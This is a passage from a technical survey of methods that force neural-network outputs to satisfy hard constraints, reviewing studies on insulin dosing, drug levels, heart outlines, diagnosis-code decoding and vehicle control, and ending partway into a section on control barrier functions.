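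The 2020 model's rules required it to recommend treatment for two groups of patients. The first had high creatinine, high blood urea nitrogen and low urine output, which together suggest failing kidneys. The second had high lactate and low bicarbonate, which can be signs of poor circulation. The researchers again removed both groups from the training data.

The table compares each constrained model with an ordinary Bayesian network on test data. The F1 score combines the share of recommended treatments that staff gave with the share of given treatments that the model recommended.

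| Experiment | Model | Violation rate | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, covered patients removed | Ordinary | 0.117 | 0.647 | 0.725 |
| | Constrained | 0.039 | 0.649 | 0.736 |
| 2019, covered patients included | Ordinary | 0.132 | 0.660 | 0.746 |
| | Constrained | 0.126 | 0.665 | 0.748 |
| 2020, covered patients removed | Ordinary | 0.783 | 0.738 | 0.222 |
| | Constrained | 0.136 | 0.706 | 0.290 |

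The column labels in the 2019 paper's table seem to be reversed. The columns labelled "unfiltered" give no violation rate for the training data, but that rate is undefined only if the researchers removed the covered patients. The paper's text also attributes the large fall in violations to the filtered data. The table above follows the text.

On this reading, the rule cut violations by two thirds when the model had no examples of the patients the rule covered, and had almost no effect when the model had many. A Bayesian prior should behave this way, but it makes the method unsuitable for enforcing a rule that the training data contradict. Staff did not always treat patients below 65, and a model trained on their decisions learned to copy them.

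The 2020 model shows the largest improvement, but Yang and colleagues measured its violation rate on 5,000 artificial points sampled from the region covered by the rules, rather than on patient data. Some of these points may be combinations of measurements that no patient has. The constrained model still broke a rule at about one point in seven. The paper describes the model's accuracy as equally high, although accuracy fell by 3.2 percentage points on the test data. The F1 score rose, and it may be the more useful measure here because treatment was much less common than no treatment.

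The 2020 paper also includes two tests outside healthcare. In the first, the model had to predict which defendants a commercial tool would label as likely to reoffend, under a rule based on whether they actually reoffended. The ordinary network gave a high-risk label to 35.5% of African American defendants and 10.8% of others. With the rule, the shares were 33.5% and 30.6%, but accuracy fell from 84% to 71%. This fall was expected because the researchers measured accuracy against the tool's own biased labels. The rule did override the training data here. Yang and colleagues attribute the same effect in a similar simulated example partly to the small size of the data set.

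The second test involved predicting financial distress. With a rule favouring borrowers under 35, the average change in credit use they needed for a better prediction fell from 0.419 to 0.379, while accuracy stayed almost the same.

### Shoulder movement with noisy sensors

The robotics experiment in the 2019 paper used recordings of people reaching for objects with their right hand. The model received the current angles, speeds and accelerations of both shoulders and predicted four shoulder angles a sixth of a second later. Yang and colleagues trained it on five movements and tested it on five others. They added random errors with a standard deviation of 2 degrees to the test data to imitate readings from cheap wearable sensors.

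| Test measure | Ordinary | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on infeasible angles | 18.4% | 0.000% |
| RMSE (scaled units) | 7.32 | 12.13 |
| Held-out log-likelihood | 101 | −684 |

The constraint almost eliminated infeasible predictions, but it increased the error by 66%. The log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives more probability to what happened, also fell sharply. If the reported log-likelihood is a total over the 142 test cases, the constrained model gave the true angles about 1/250 of the probability density that the unconstrained model gave them in a typical case. The paper describes the predictive performance of the two models as "similar", which does not fit these results. The constrained model was also worse on the training data, with an RMSE of 1.25 compared with 0.93 for the unconstrained model.

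One possible explanation is that the constrained distributions became too narrow. If a forecast is wrong by 4 degrees, reducing its standard deviation from 4 degrees to 1 lowers the log-likelihood by about 6. The published measures cannot separate overconfidence from the larger errors as causes of the fall.

Yang and colleagues also based the limits on the smallest and largest angles across all the reaching movements in the data set, not on anatomy. A shoulder can move much further than most reaching requires, so many of the "infeasible" angles may have been possible. If the test movements were used to set the limits, the limits also gave the constrained model some information about those movements. With only ten movements and one random split, the experiment is good evidence that the method can suppress violations under added noise, but weak evidence about how it affects accuracy.

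### Projecting a whole distribution

Newer methods build the constraint into the predicted distribution. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (Utkarsh, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) describes one called ProbHardE2E. The backbone network predicts a mean and a covariance, which describes how uncertain each output is and how the outputs vary together. A constraint layer then projects both, and training adjusts the backbone through this layer.

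Suppose a heart model predicts three volumes, each with its own uncertainty. The stroke volume is the blood pumped in one beat, so ESV plus stroke volume must equal EDV. The raw means are 6 mL out:

| Volume | Raw mean (mL) | Raw standard deviation | Projected mean | Projected standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDV | 120 | 10 | 124 | 5.8 |
| ESV | 50 | 5 | 49 | 4.6 |
| Stroke volume | 76 | 5 | 75 | 4.6 |

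The layer uses an oblique projection, which changes each mean in proportion to its variance (the square of its standard deviation), so EDV moves four times as far as the other two. An orthogonal projection would move each mean by 2 mL regardless of its uncertainty. After the oblique projection, the three volumes vary together so that every sample satisfies the equality exactly. The equality also adds information, so all three standard deviations fall.

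The calculation is exact only for linear equalities. For other rules, ProbHardE2E projects the mean and adjusts the covariance using the slope of the projection at the original mean. This can fail for an inequality. In the shoulder example, the mean of 176 degrees is already feasible, so the layer changes nothing and 16% of the probability stays beyond the limit. If the mean were 182, the layer would move it to 180, and because the slope at 182 is zero, the forecast would put all its probability on 180 degrees. To make every sample feasible, developers have to project each sample, which ProbHardE2E also allows.

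Utkarsh and colleagues compared correction during training with correction added afterwards. They scored the forecasts by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = E|Y − y| − ½ E|Y − Y′|

Here y is the true value, Y and Y′ are two independent samples from the forecast, and E means the average. Lower scores are better, and a forecast scores low by being close to the truth and no wider than necessary. If the forecast is a single number, the score is the absolute error.

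The table lists scores, in thousandths, for simulated physical processes that must conserve a quantity such as heat. The last three rows cover versions of the porous-material problem with a nonlinear rule and increasingly sharp changes in the solution.

| Problem | No constraint | Corrected after training | During training, oblique | During training, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat flow | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
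| Flow through porous material | 2.02 | 2.03 | 2.01 | 1.80 |
| Moving front | 3.98 | 3.88 | 4.19 | 2.94 |
| Melting front | 9.51 | 7.85 | 7.52 | 14.15 |
| Nonlinear, least sharp | 2.08 | 1.90 | 0.86 | 1.13 |
| Nonlinear, sharper | 2.37 | 2.26 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Nonlinear, sharpest | 2.72 | 2.33 | 1.08 | 0.56 |

The better of the two projections always beat correction after training, by a wide margin when the rule was nonlinear. But developers would have to know which one to choose, because the orthogonal version was much worse on the melting front and the oblique version, the default, was worse on the moving front. In the two sharper nonlinear problems, the oblique version also had larger squared errors than correction after training, despite its better CRPS.

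The other test used five sets of forecasts in which regional figures had to add up to totals. Correcting the forecasts during training gave a better average score on all five than correcting them afterwards. On road traffic, however, a model with no constraint did better than either.

Projecting the mean and covariance about doubled training time compared with an unconstrained model. Projecting 100 samples at every training step took 3.3 to 4.6 times as long as projecting the mean and covariance.

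### Generating only feasible samples

Reparameterisation also works for distributions. The network predicts a distribution over unconstrained numbers, and a formula turns each draw into a feasible output. For the heart volumes, the model could draw the raw numbers a and b from normal distributions and put each pair through the same softplus and sigmoid formulas.

Bekele and D'Oria (2026), in *SLP-ProbHard*, apply this approach to several types of rule. For linear equalities, it needs fewer random numbers than there are outputs. In the three-volume example, the model can draw ESV and stroke volume and add them to get EDV.

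The formula also determines whether an output can lie exactly on a limit. To keep values in order, Bekele and D'Oria use

yₖ = yₖ₋₁ + max(0, zₖ)

where zₖ is normally distributed. Two neighbouring values are equal whenever zₖ is negative, which happens 31% of the time if its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. With softplus instead of the maximum, they would never be exactly equal. The maximum suits a drug dose, which is often exactly zero, while softplus suits the volumes of a beating heart.

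Bekele and D'Oria compared their method, SLP-ProbHard, with ProbHardE2E on an artificial problem with 11 outputs and three linear equalities. Neither method violated the equalities by more than the tolerance of 0.00001. SLP-ProbHard had a 1.3% lower squared error, and ProbHardE2E had a 1.2% lower CRPS. Their 90% intervals contained the true value 78.6% and 80.9% of the time, so both were overconfident.

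They also predicted seven levels of river flow, from low to high, for seven Italian river basins. In the version with a nonlinear rule, correcting an ordinary model after training gave the best CRPS, 3.57, compared with 4.05 for SLP-ProbHard and 4.18 for correction during training. This contradicts the pattern Utkarsh and colleagues found. The correction was a five-step approximation, not an exact projection, and the data came from a hydrological simulation of a single region. Still, developers should test correction after training before adopting the more complicated alternative.

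### Truncation and calibration

Truncation removes the infeasible part of a distribution and scales up the rest so that the total probability is 1 again:

p_new(y) = p(y) / P(C) if y is feasible, and 0 otherwise

P(C) is the probability that the original distribution assigns to the feasible set. Rejection sampling produces the truncated distribution without calculating P(C), which is difficult when there are many outputs. This form of truncation cannot enforce an equality, because a continuous distribution assigns zero probability to exact equality and every sample would be rejected.

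For the shoulder forecast, P(C) is 0.84. Truncation and projection of each sample both remove the infeasible 16%, but they put it in different places:

| Forecast | Mean (degrees) | Standard deviation | Probability above 180 | Probability of exactly 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 176.0 | 4.0 | 16% | 0% |
| Each sample projected | 175.7 | 3.5 | 0% | 16% |
| Truncated | 174.8 | 3.2 | 0% | 0% |

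If the limit is correct, the true angle is always feasible, so truncation raises the probability density there by 19% and improves this forecast's log-likelihood. If the limit is wrong and the true angle is 182, truncation gives that angle a probability of zero.

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Truncation doesn't ensure this, and it can make a bad forecast look more certain. Suppose a faulty sensor leads the model to predict a mean of 190 degrees with a standard deviation of 4. Only 0.6% of this distribution is feasible, which is a strong sign that something is wrong. After truncation, the forecast looks precise, with a mean of 178.7 degrees, a standard deviation of 1.2, and a 90% interval from about 176 to 180. Developers should therefore record P(C) along with the truncated forecast.

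Methods that produce only feasible samples have calibration problems too. The 90% intervals of SLP-ProbHard contained the true river flow only 72%, 71% and 65% of the time in the three versions of the task. In the first version, a projection method's intervals contained the true flow more often (76% of the time), even though SLP-ProbHard's were 57% wider on average.

Developers also need to check how often a forecast puts an output exactly on a limit. In an artificial test of ordered values, neighbouring values were equal in 25.5% of cases. SLP-ProbHard predicted equality 20.8% of the time, and projection predicted it 39.6% of the time. In another test, shares had to add up to 1, and 25.0% of the true shares were zero. Projection predicted zero 24.6% of the time, which was closer than SLP-ProbHard's 18.0%.

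## Examples from healthcare

In their intensive-care experiments, Yang and colleagues tested output constraints on stored hospital records. Studies of drug levels, glucose forecasts and heart images have also relied on stored or simulated data. Neural-network insulin controllers, by contrast, have dosed small groups of patients.

### Drug levels between blood samples

People with severe haemophilia A have too little factor VIII, a protein that helps blood clot, and receive regular injections of it. The same dose per kilogram can produce peak levels that differ tenfold between patients, so doctors would like to predict each patient's level. *On inductive biases for the robust and interpretable prediction of drug concentrations* (Janssen, Bennis and colleagues, 2024) combines a neural network with a compartment model, a set of equations for how a drug spreads through the body and leaves it.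 The network predicts four numbers from a patient's weight, height and age, and the equations use these numbers and the dose to calculate the drug level at every moment.

One of the four numbers is the central volume, in which the drug first dissolves. Just after a quick injection, the level is roughly

peak = dose / central volume

A typical man has about 46 to 52 mL of plasma (the liquid part of blood) per kilogram, or about 3.4 L at a weight of 70 kg. A dose of 3,500 international units (IU) should therefore give him a peak concentration of about 100 IU per decilitre (IU/dL). If the network predicts a central volume of 0.26 L, the predicted peak rises to about 1,350 IU/dL. Some unconstrained networks predicted peaks as high as 1,340 IU/dL.

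Janssen and colleagues ruled out extreme values by passing each of the four numbers through a scaled sigmoid:

| Predicted number | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance (plasma cleared of the drug per hour) | 0 L/h | 0.5 L/h |
| Central volume | 0.3 L | 7 L |
| Flow between the two compartments | 0.05 L/h | 0.5 L/h |
| Volume of the second compartment | 0 L | 2 L |

They first tested the limits on simulated patients, for whom the true level is known at every moment. They trained 100 networks of each type on 20, 60 or 120 patients, and called a network divergent if its RMSE was more than 1.5 times the median. The table gives the median RMSE in IU/dL, with the share of divergent networks in brackets.

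| Constraint | 20 patients | 60 patients | 120 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 (18%) | 13.1 (0%) | 12.3 (0%) |
| Sigmoid limits | 14.9 (3%) | 12.6 (0%) | 12.0 (0%) |
| Same flow and second volume for every patient | 13.9 (0%) | 12.9 (0%) | 12.3 (1%) |

With 20 patients, the limits prevented most of the very bad networks but did not make the typical network more accurate. No networks diverged with 60 or more patients, even without the limits. The method in the last row did best with 20 patients, but it had an advantage because the simulated patients actually shared the same flow and second volume.

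The blood samples did not prevent the false peaks because few were taken near a peak. Patients gave samples about 4, 24 and 48 hours after the dose, but the blood level peaks within minutes. Training compared the predicted curve with the data only at the sampled times, so it did not penalize a network for predicting an absurd level in between.

Suppose one network predicts that the drug dissolves in a single volume of 3 L. A dose of 3,500 IU then gives a peak of 117 IU/dL. Another network predicts a central volume of 0.26 L and a second volume of 2.74 L, with a rapid flow between them. This gives a peak of about 1,350 IU/dL, but the drug soon spreads through both volumes, which also total 3 L. If the drug takes half an hour to spread and the body removes little of it in that time, the two curves almost coincide from the 4-hour sample onward.

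The simulated sampling times varied, so on average about one patient in 20 had a sample in the first hour. Some of the small training sets would have contained no such patient, which may help explain why divergent networks were concentrated in particular training sets.

The limits do not exclude every false peak, since they allow a central volume of 0.3 L, which would give the 70 kg man a peak of almost 1,200 IU/dL. Part of their benefit probably comes from better starting values for training. A raw output of zero gives a central volume of 3.65 L with the sigmoid limits, but only 0.69 L with the softplus function that the unconstrained networks used to keep their numbers positive. Consistent with this, an earlier method that improved the starting values without using limits reduced the share of divergent networks from 18% to 6%. A drawback of the sigmoid is that some predictions became stuck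 on its flat parts early in training.

On data from 69 real patients, the limits reduced the average RMSE from 14.8 to 14.1 IU/dL, while the best conventional model had an RMSE of 13.7. The improvement of 0.7 from the limits is small compared with the standard deviation between test groups, which was about 2.5. Each patient also had only three samples, taken at about the same times as in the simulated data, so the RMSE cannot show whether the predicted peaks were right. Janssen and colleagues judged the constrained curves to be more realistic based on their shape.

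The method is not yet ready to guide dosing. The study covered only one drug, which behaves simply in the body, and did not use the predictions to treat anyone. A doctor who relied on a predicted peak that was too high might give too little factor VIII before an operation, so the next test should include blood samples taken soon after the injection.

### The direction of a response to insulin

If everything else stays the same, more insulin should lower a person's glucose, but a network can learn the opposite and still forecast plausible values. People with type 1 diabetes often inject insulin when their glucose is already high or rising, so in their records insulin often comes before high glucose. Limits on the forecast itself would not catch this error, because the error is in how the forecast changes with the dose.

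In *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026) tested networks proposed as "digital twins", models of a single patient on which a clinician could try out a treatment. They trained separate networks for 13 patients in Manchester and 12 in the American data set OhioT1DM. Each network read six hours of glucose, insulin and meal data and predicted glucose five minutes ahead. For longer forecasts, it repeated this step, using its own predictions as new inputs.

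The researchers encouraged the right direction with a penalty. During training, they ran the network once on the real inputs and once with the amount of active insulin raised by 50%. The penalty was

max(0, forecast with more insulin − original forecast)

A similar term penalised forecasts that fell when the carbohydrate input increased. Some versions were also trained with part of the glucose history hidden, to make them rely more on the treatment data.

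To test whether insulin lowered or raised the predicted glucose, the researchers added between 2 and 15 units of insulin to the inputs and had each network forecast the next two hours. They fitted a line to the predicted changes in glucose across the doses. A negative slope means that larger doses lower the forecast. Each pair of values in the table is for Manchester and Ohio.

| Model | RMSE at 5 minutes (mg/dL) | RMSE at 120 minutes (mg/dL) | Slope (mg/dL per unit of insulin) |
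|---|---|---|---|
| Last value held constant | 6.6 / 6.7 | 58.9 / 58.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Plain network | 6.6 / 5.9 | 64.2 / 67.9 | −1.98 / −0.52 |
| Hidden glucose, no penalty | 8.5 / 13.7 | 66.4 / 73.0 | +0.07 / +1.70 |
| Hidden glucose and penalty | 8.2 / 13.2 | 69.3 / 72.5 | −5.24 / −3.37 |
| Penalty only | 6.9 / 6.3 | 75.0 / 88.1 | −7.06 / −7.27 |

The plain network was the most accurate neural model for five-minute forecasts in both groups, but its predictions responded only weakly to insulin. At 60 and 120 minutes, the simplest forecast, which repeats the last measured value, was more accurate than every neural model. That forecast cannot respond to insulin, so a developer who chose a digital twin by its long-range accuracy would end up with one that is useless for trying out treatments.

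Part of the networks' disadvantage came from training them on single steps but testing them on repeated steps. Retraining the plain network on repeated steps lowered its error at 120 minutes to 60.1 and 63.5 mg/dL, which was still higher than the error from repeating the last value. The study did not test networks that predict two hours ahead in one step, so the result may not apply to them.

Without the penalty, the version with hidden glucose had a positive slope in both groups, which is the wrong sign. Hiding glucose was partly responsible, because the plain network also had no penalty and its average slope was still negative. The penalty lowered the slope by 5 to 7 mg/dL per unit whether or not glucose was hidden, while hiding glucose raised it by about 2 to 4. In these tests, the penalty therefore improved the predicted response to insulin, and hiding part of the history made it worse.

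Individual failures don't show in the averages. The network's slope had the wrong sign for 11 of the 25 patients when glucose was hidden and there was no penalty, for 6 with the plain network, and for 1 with both hidden glucose and the penalty. The advantage of the last version over the plain network was statistically significant in the Ohio group but not in the Manchester group.

The penalty is a soft constraint, so it does not guarantee that the forecast moves in the right direction. Even with it, about 12% of the tested doses in Manchester and 7% in Ohio failed to lower the forecast. During training, the penalty also applied only to single five-minute steps, while the test used 24 steps in a row.

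A firmer method restricts the signs of the network's weights. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a glucose model in which Kushner and colleagues restricted the weights on insulin so that insulin could only lower the predicted glucose. Kushner had also found that standard training produces glucose models that contradict known physiology. If such a network uses its own forecasts as inputs, developers also need to prevent a lower past glucose from raising the next forecast. Otherwise, a correct first response to insulin could reverse a few steps later.

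The study tested only the direction of the response, which is not enough to show that a network can choose a correct dose. In the Manchester group, the patients' own treatment settings imply that one unit of insulin should lower glucose by 32 mg/dL on average. That figure covers the whole action of a dose, not just the first two hours, but it is still about six times the slope of the version with hidden glucose and the penalty. Patients with a higher recorded sensitivity to insulin also did not have clearly steeper slopes. Ibrahim and colleagues describe their test as a preliminary screen and do not recommend any of the networks for choosing doses.

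### Insulin controllers tested in people

An artificial pancreas measures glucose with a sensor, calculates an insulin dose and delivers it through a pump. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low glucose, so the most important constraint is an upper limit on the dose. This limit is a norm, because the pump can physically deliver more.

The limit has to take earlier doses into account, since insulin keeps working for hours. Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints for a Hybrid Artificial Pancreas*, explain that some systems therefore cap the insulin on board, the amount still active in the body. In its simplest form, such a rule gives

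delivered dose = max(0, min(requested dose, cap − insulin on board))

Suppose active insulin is capped at 4 units and 3.2 units are still active. If a neural network outputs a dose of 1.5 units, the pump delivers 0.8. Active insulin stays within the cap whatever the network outputs, as long as the estimate of active insulin is right. A low cap protects against overdoses but may leave glucose too high after a large meal. A suitable cap can change during the day, and Bertachi and colleagues propose an algorithm that adjusts it in real time.

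Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia trained a neural network to reproduce an existing controller. The trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), identifies the original as the university's model predictive controller. Such controllers use a model of the patient to predict the effects of possible doses before choosing one, which takes a lot of computation. A network trained on the controller's choices can return a similar dose much faster.

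According to the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), 15 adults with type 1 diabetes tested each of the two controllers for 20 hours in back-to-back sessions at a hotel, following their daily routines as closely as possible. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a review of such systems, reports that glucose was in the target range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.5% with the original controller. It was below 70 mg/dL 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the original. The network needed one sixth of the computation, which would make it easier to run on a small pump.

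These results are good evidence that the network can copy the controller under ordinary conditions, but weak evidence about rare dosing errors. If the network chose a dose every five minutes for 20 hours, it made 240 decisions per person and 3,600 in total. Even if none was dangerous and all were independent, the true rate of dangerous decisions could still be about 1 in 1,200, or one every four days for each patient.

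A neural network trained to copy a controller also does not get the original's limits as hard constraints. If the original never exceeds a certain dose, the network will usually stay within that limit on inputs like those in its training data, but it could exceed the limit on other inputs. The University of Virginia's account does not mention a separate cap on the network's doses. A cap in the pump's software would enforce the limit even if the network copied the original poorly.

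A later version of the network was small enough to fit existing pump hardware. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) tested it in six adults during a week of normal life and compared it with a week of their usual care.

The network took up 11 kilobytes, about 1/300 the size of the previous version. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a systematic review, reports that average glucose fell from 168 to 161 mg/dL, even though users did not have to announce their meals. Glucose was in the target range 67.7% of the time and below 70 mg/dL 1.6% of the time.

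The review also reports that 99% of the small network's doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, a tiny difference, with no deviations when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. But this figure places no limit on the error in the other 1%, which would be about 20 doses per person per week at one dose every five minutes. A cap covers these cases, so *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* supports the feasibility of the approach more strongly than its safety in the worst case.

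Capping an insulin dose limits the size of a mistake but doesn't prevent it. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a system in which a neural network detects meals and recommends insulin for them. It detected 83.3% of meals, after 26 minutes on average, but 16.6% of its detections were false. A dose for a meal that the patient didn't eat may be within the limit and still lower glucose too far.

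Insulin controllers are closer to clinical use than the other examples here, but those that use neural networks are still experimental. The University of Virginia says its network needs more research before patients can use it. Control-IQ, an earlier artificial pancreas based on the university's work, is approved in the US for people aged 2 and over.

### Heart outlines that always pass the checks

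Painchaud and colleagues compared 11 methods for outlining the heart, and all of them produced some invalid outlines. They also built a correction step that works with any of the methods. It leaves valid outlines unchanged and replaces each invalid one with a similar valid shape.

Direct projection would be very difficult, because rules such as "no holes" have no useful gradient and an outline consists of thousands of pixels. The researchers therefore used outlines by medical experts to train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each outline to 32 numbers and then reconstructs it. They then generated millions of new sets of 32 numbers and kept 4 million whose reconstructed shapes passed every anatomical check.

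The correction then has four steps:

1. The autoencoder compresses the invalid outline to 32 numbers, z.
2. The software finds the nearest of the 4 million stored sets, z′.
3. It searches for the smallest α between 0 and 1 for which z + α(z′ − z) gives a valid shape.
4. The autoencoder turns the result back into an outline.

The search halves the remaining range with each test. Suppose shapes become valid once α reaches 0.3. The software tests 0.5, which is valid, then 0.25, which is not, then 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.28125. It stops after five tests and uses 0.3125, the smallest value that passed. If no intermediate shape passes, it can still use the stored shape, at α = 1.

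The table shows the effect on three of the 11 MRI methods, using a test set of 1,076 images. The last two columns give the average error in the left ventricle's ejection fraction, in percentage points.

| Method | Invalid originally | Invalid after autoencoder alone | Invalid after full correction | Error originally | Error after full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 128 | 21 | 0 | 2.16 | 2.20 |
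| Trained with a soft constraint | 139 | 41 | 0 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| Most invalid outlines | 572 | 182 | 0 | 6.22 | 9.10 |

The full correction removed every invalid outline from the results of all 11 methods. Passing the outlines through the autoencoder without the search removed most of the invalid ones, but couldn't guarantee valid results because an autoencoder is an ordinary network. For most methods, the correction barely changed the ejection fraction. But it made the worst method much less accurate, which suggests that a badly wrong outline may not contain enough information to find the right valid one.

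On 2,000 ultrasound images, the correction removed all the invalid outlines produced by six of the seven methods. Two invalid outlines remained for the seventh, an older method that does not use deep learning, so developers should run the anatomical checks again on the final outline.

The checks also apply to one image at a time, so the software could approve an outline of the ventricle at its emptiest that is larger than the outline at its fullest. Both shapes would be anatomically valid, but together they would give a negative ejection fraction. A rule that ESV must not exceed EDV has to apply to both images together, or to the volumes that the software calculates from them.

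Painchaud and colleagues chose the thresholds for their checks so that no clinically relevant outline in the training data would fail. The data included healthy and diseased hearts, but an unusual heart could still fall outside the thresholds, and the correction would then replace its true shape with a more typical one. The method also requires the original outline to have roughly the right position and orientation. It took about a second per image, which is fast enough for many scans. The tests used stored images, so they did not measure whether the corrections would help cardiologists make better decisions.

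### Diagnosis codes that do not exist

Hospitals record diagnoses as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which Sirocchi and colleagues describe as a hierarchy of 21 broad categories that branch into more specific ones. A conventional classifier has one output for each code on a fixed list, so it cannot return a code outside that list. A language model writes a code piece by piece, so it can produce one that looks right but does not exist.

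In the American version of the ICD, the codes I50.20 to I50.23 describe four forms of systolic heart failure, in which the heart contracts too weakly. A model that has seen many such codes might write I50.24, which has no meaning.

Restricted decoding prevents this by applying truncation to one token at a time. A language model builds text from tokens, which are short strings of characters, and gives every possible next token a probability. Before the model selects one, the software sets a token's probability to zero unless adding it to the text so far produces the beginning of a valid code. The software then scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

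Suppose the model has written "I50.2" and gives the next digit these probabilities:

| Next digit | Original probability | After restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 4% | 8% |
| 0 | 1% | 2% |

The model can no longer write I50.24, and the most probable code is now I50.23. The software must also stop the model from ending too early, for example at I50.2, which is only a heading. Together, these rules are a hard constraint because they guarantee that every finished code is on the list, whatever the model's weights. They require only a list of codes and a quick check at each step.

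Restricting one token at a time can change which valid code the model prefers. Suppose the model gives a 60% probability to starting with I50.2 and 40% to starting with I50.3. After I50.2, it puts 90% of its probability on the nonexistent I50.24 and 10% on I50.22. After I50.3, it always writes I50.32, a valid code for a different form of heart failure. The complete codes then have these probabilities:

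| Code | Original | Restricted token by token | Invalid codes removed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| I50.24 (nonexistent) | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| I50.22 | 6% | 60% | 13% |
| I50.32 | 40% | 40% | 87% |

Restricting the output at each step favours I50.22, although the model originally assigned I50.32 almost seven times the probability. This happens because the model selects I50.2 before the software removes the invalid ending. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping several possible codes and comparing their original total probabilities once the codes are complete.

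The list of valid codes can depend on the input. The American codes change every year, so the software needs the version in force on the date of the patient's visit. Some codes also cannot be used together, so the software must account for the codes that the model has already written. For example, a record should not list both type 1 and type 2 diabetes for the same patient.

None of these rules checks whether the patient has the disease. E10.9 means type 1 diabetes without complications and E11.9 means type 2, and restricted decoding accepts either one for any patient. Restricted decoding can also make errors harder to notice, because a billing system can easily reject the nonexistent code I50.24 but not a valid code for the wrong form of heart failure. Developers should record how much probability the restriction removed and send cases where it removed a large share to a human coder. They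 should also measure accuracy against the patients' records, because a count of nonexistent codes will be zero for any model that uses the restriction.

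## Examples from robots and vehicles

When a network's output is a motor command, the machine carries it out almost at once, and the next command starts from the resulting state. So while a forecast only has to be feasible, a motor command must also leave the machine in a state from which another feasible command exists.

Almost all the experiments below are simulations. The one hardware test, on a four-legged robot, comes at the end.

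### Running out of permitted actions

A robot that moves at v m/s and can brake at b m/s² needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. If b is 1 m/s² and the robot moves at 1 m/s, it needs 0.5 m. If an obstacle is 0.3 m ahead, the robot will hit it whatever the network commands. The set of actions that avoid a collision is empty, so no constraint layer can return a safe action.

The mistake happened at an earlier step. Suppose the same robot is moving at 0.7 m/s with a gap of 0.35 m and receives a new command every 0.1 s. It needs 0.245 m to stop, so it is still safe. The table shows the results of four possible commands.

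| Acceleration for 0.1 s (m/s²) | New speed (m/s) | New gap (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.275 | 0.320 |
| 0.45 | 0.745 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.280 | 0.245 |
| −1 | 0.60 | 0.285 | 0.180 |

None of these commands causes a collision within the 0.1 s, but after the first one, the robot will hit the obstacle at about 0.3 m/s even if it brakes fully from then on. A layer that checks only the motor's limits and the robot's current position would allow this command.

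Developers therefore have to define C(x) to account for what happens after each action. Here, the robot must still be able to stop after the command, which limits the acceleration to between −1 and about 0.45 m/s². If every permitted action leads to a state that also has a permitted action, the robot will always have one available. Control engineers call a set of states invariant if the machine never leaves it once inside.

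### Following another car

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a suitable distance from the car ahead. Engineers usually write such controllers by hand, and Brosowsky and colleagues point out that each improvement adds special cases and settings until tuning them becomes tedious. They designed a version in which a neural network chooses the acceleration. The network receives the distance to the car ahead, that car's relative speed and acceleration, and its own car's speed. ConstraintNet, their constraint layer, then returns

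acceleration = w × a_min + (1 − w) × a_max

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the network controls. If the permitted interval runs from −3.5 to 0.8 m/s² and w is 0.3, the car brakes gently at 0.49 m/s².

The lower limit can come from ISO 15622, an international standard that restricts how hard a cruise control may brake at each speed. The upper limit, a_max, is based on the look-ahead. It is the largest acceleration the network can request that still lets the following car brake, within its deceleration and jerk limits, without coming too close to the car ahead. The calculation assumes that the car ahead keeps its present acceleration and that the following car starts with the requested acceleration.

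The jerk limit can add substantially to a car's stopping distance. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in 50 m if the brakes reach full force instantly, but in about 60 m if the force builds up evenly over one second.

The design's weak point is its assumption that the car ahead will hold its speed. Suppose both cars travel at a steady 20 m/s, 20 m apart. Under this assumption, the follower has no reason to slow down. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m, which leaves the follower 45 m to stop. The follower needs 50 m even if its brakes act instantly, so the cars collide. A stricter rule would allow for the car ahead braking as hard as it can at any moment. At 20 m/s, this requires a gap of at least 25 m, or about 35 m with the slower brakes.

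The software also has to detect when the interval is empty and switch to a fallback. For example, if the car would have to brake at 5 m/s² to stay clear but the standard allows only 3.5 m/s², a_max is below a_min. The formula still returns a number between the two, which satisfies neither rule.

Brosowsky and colleagues planned to train the controller by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and learns from a score. Their preprint describes the controller without testing it. In the conference version, they report that the constraints made this training safe and that ConstraintNet improved performance. With the layer in place during training, no practice run has to end early because of a crash. Keck, Zöllner and colleagues (2021) developed the idea further in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cruise Control*. Their permitted sets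 depend on the current state, and their main goal is to avoid rear-end collisions.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a safety limit into a rule for each command. Developers choose a function h of the machine's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe. They then require

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The number α sets how quickly the machine may use up its remaining room, h. The machine can approach the limit quickly when h is large, but the permitted approach speed falls to zero as h does.

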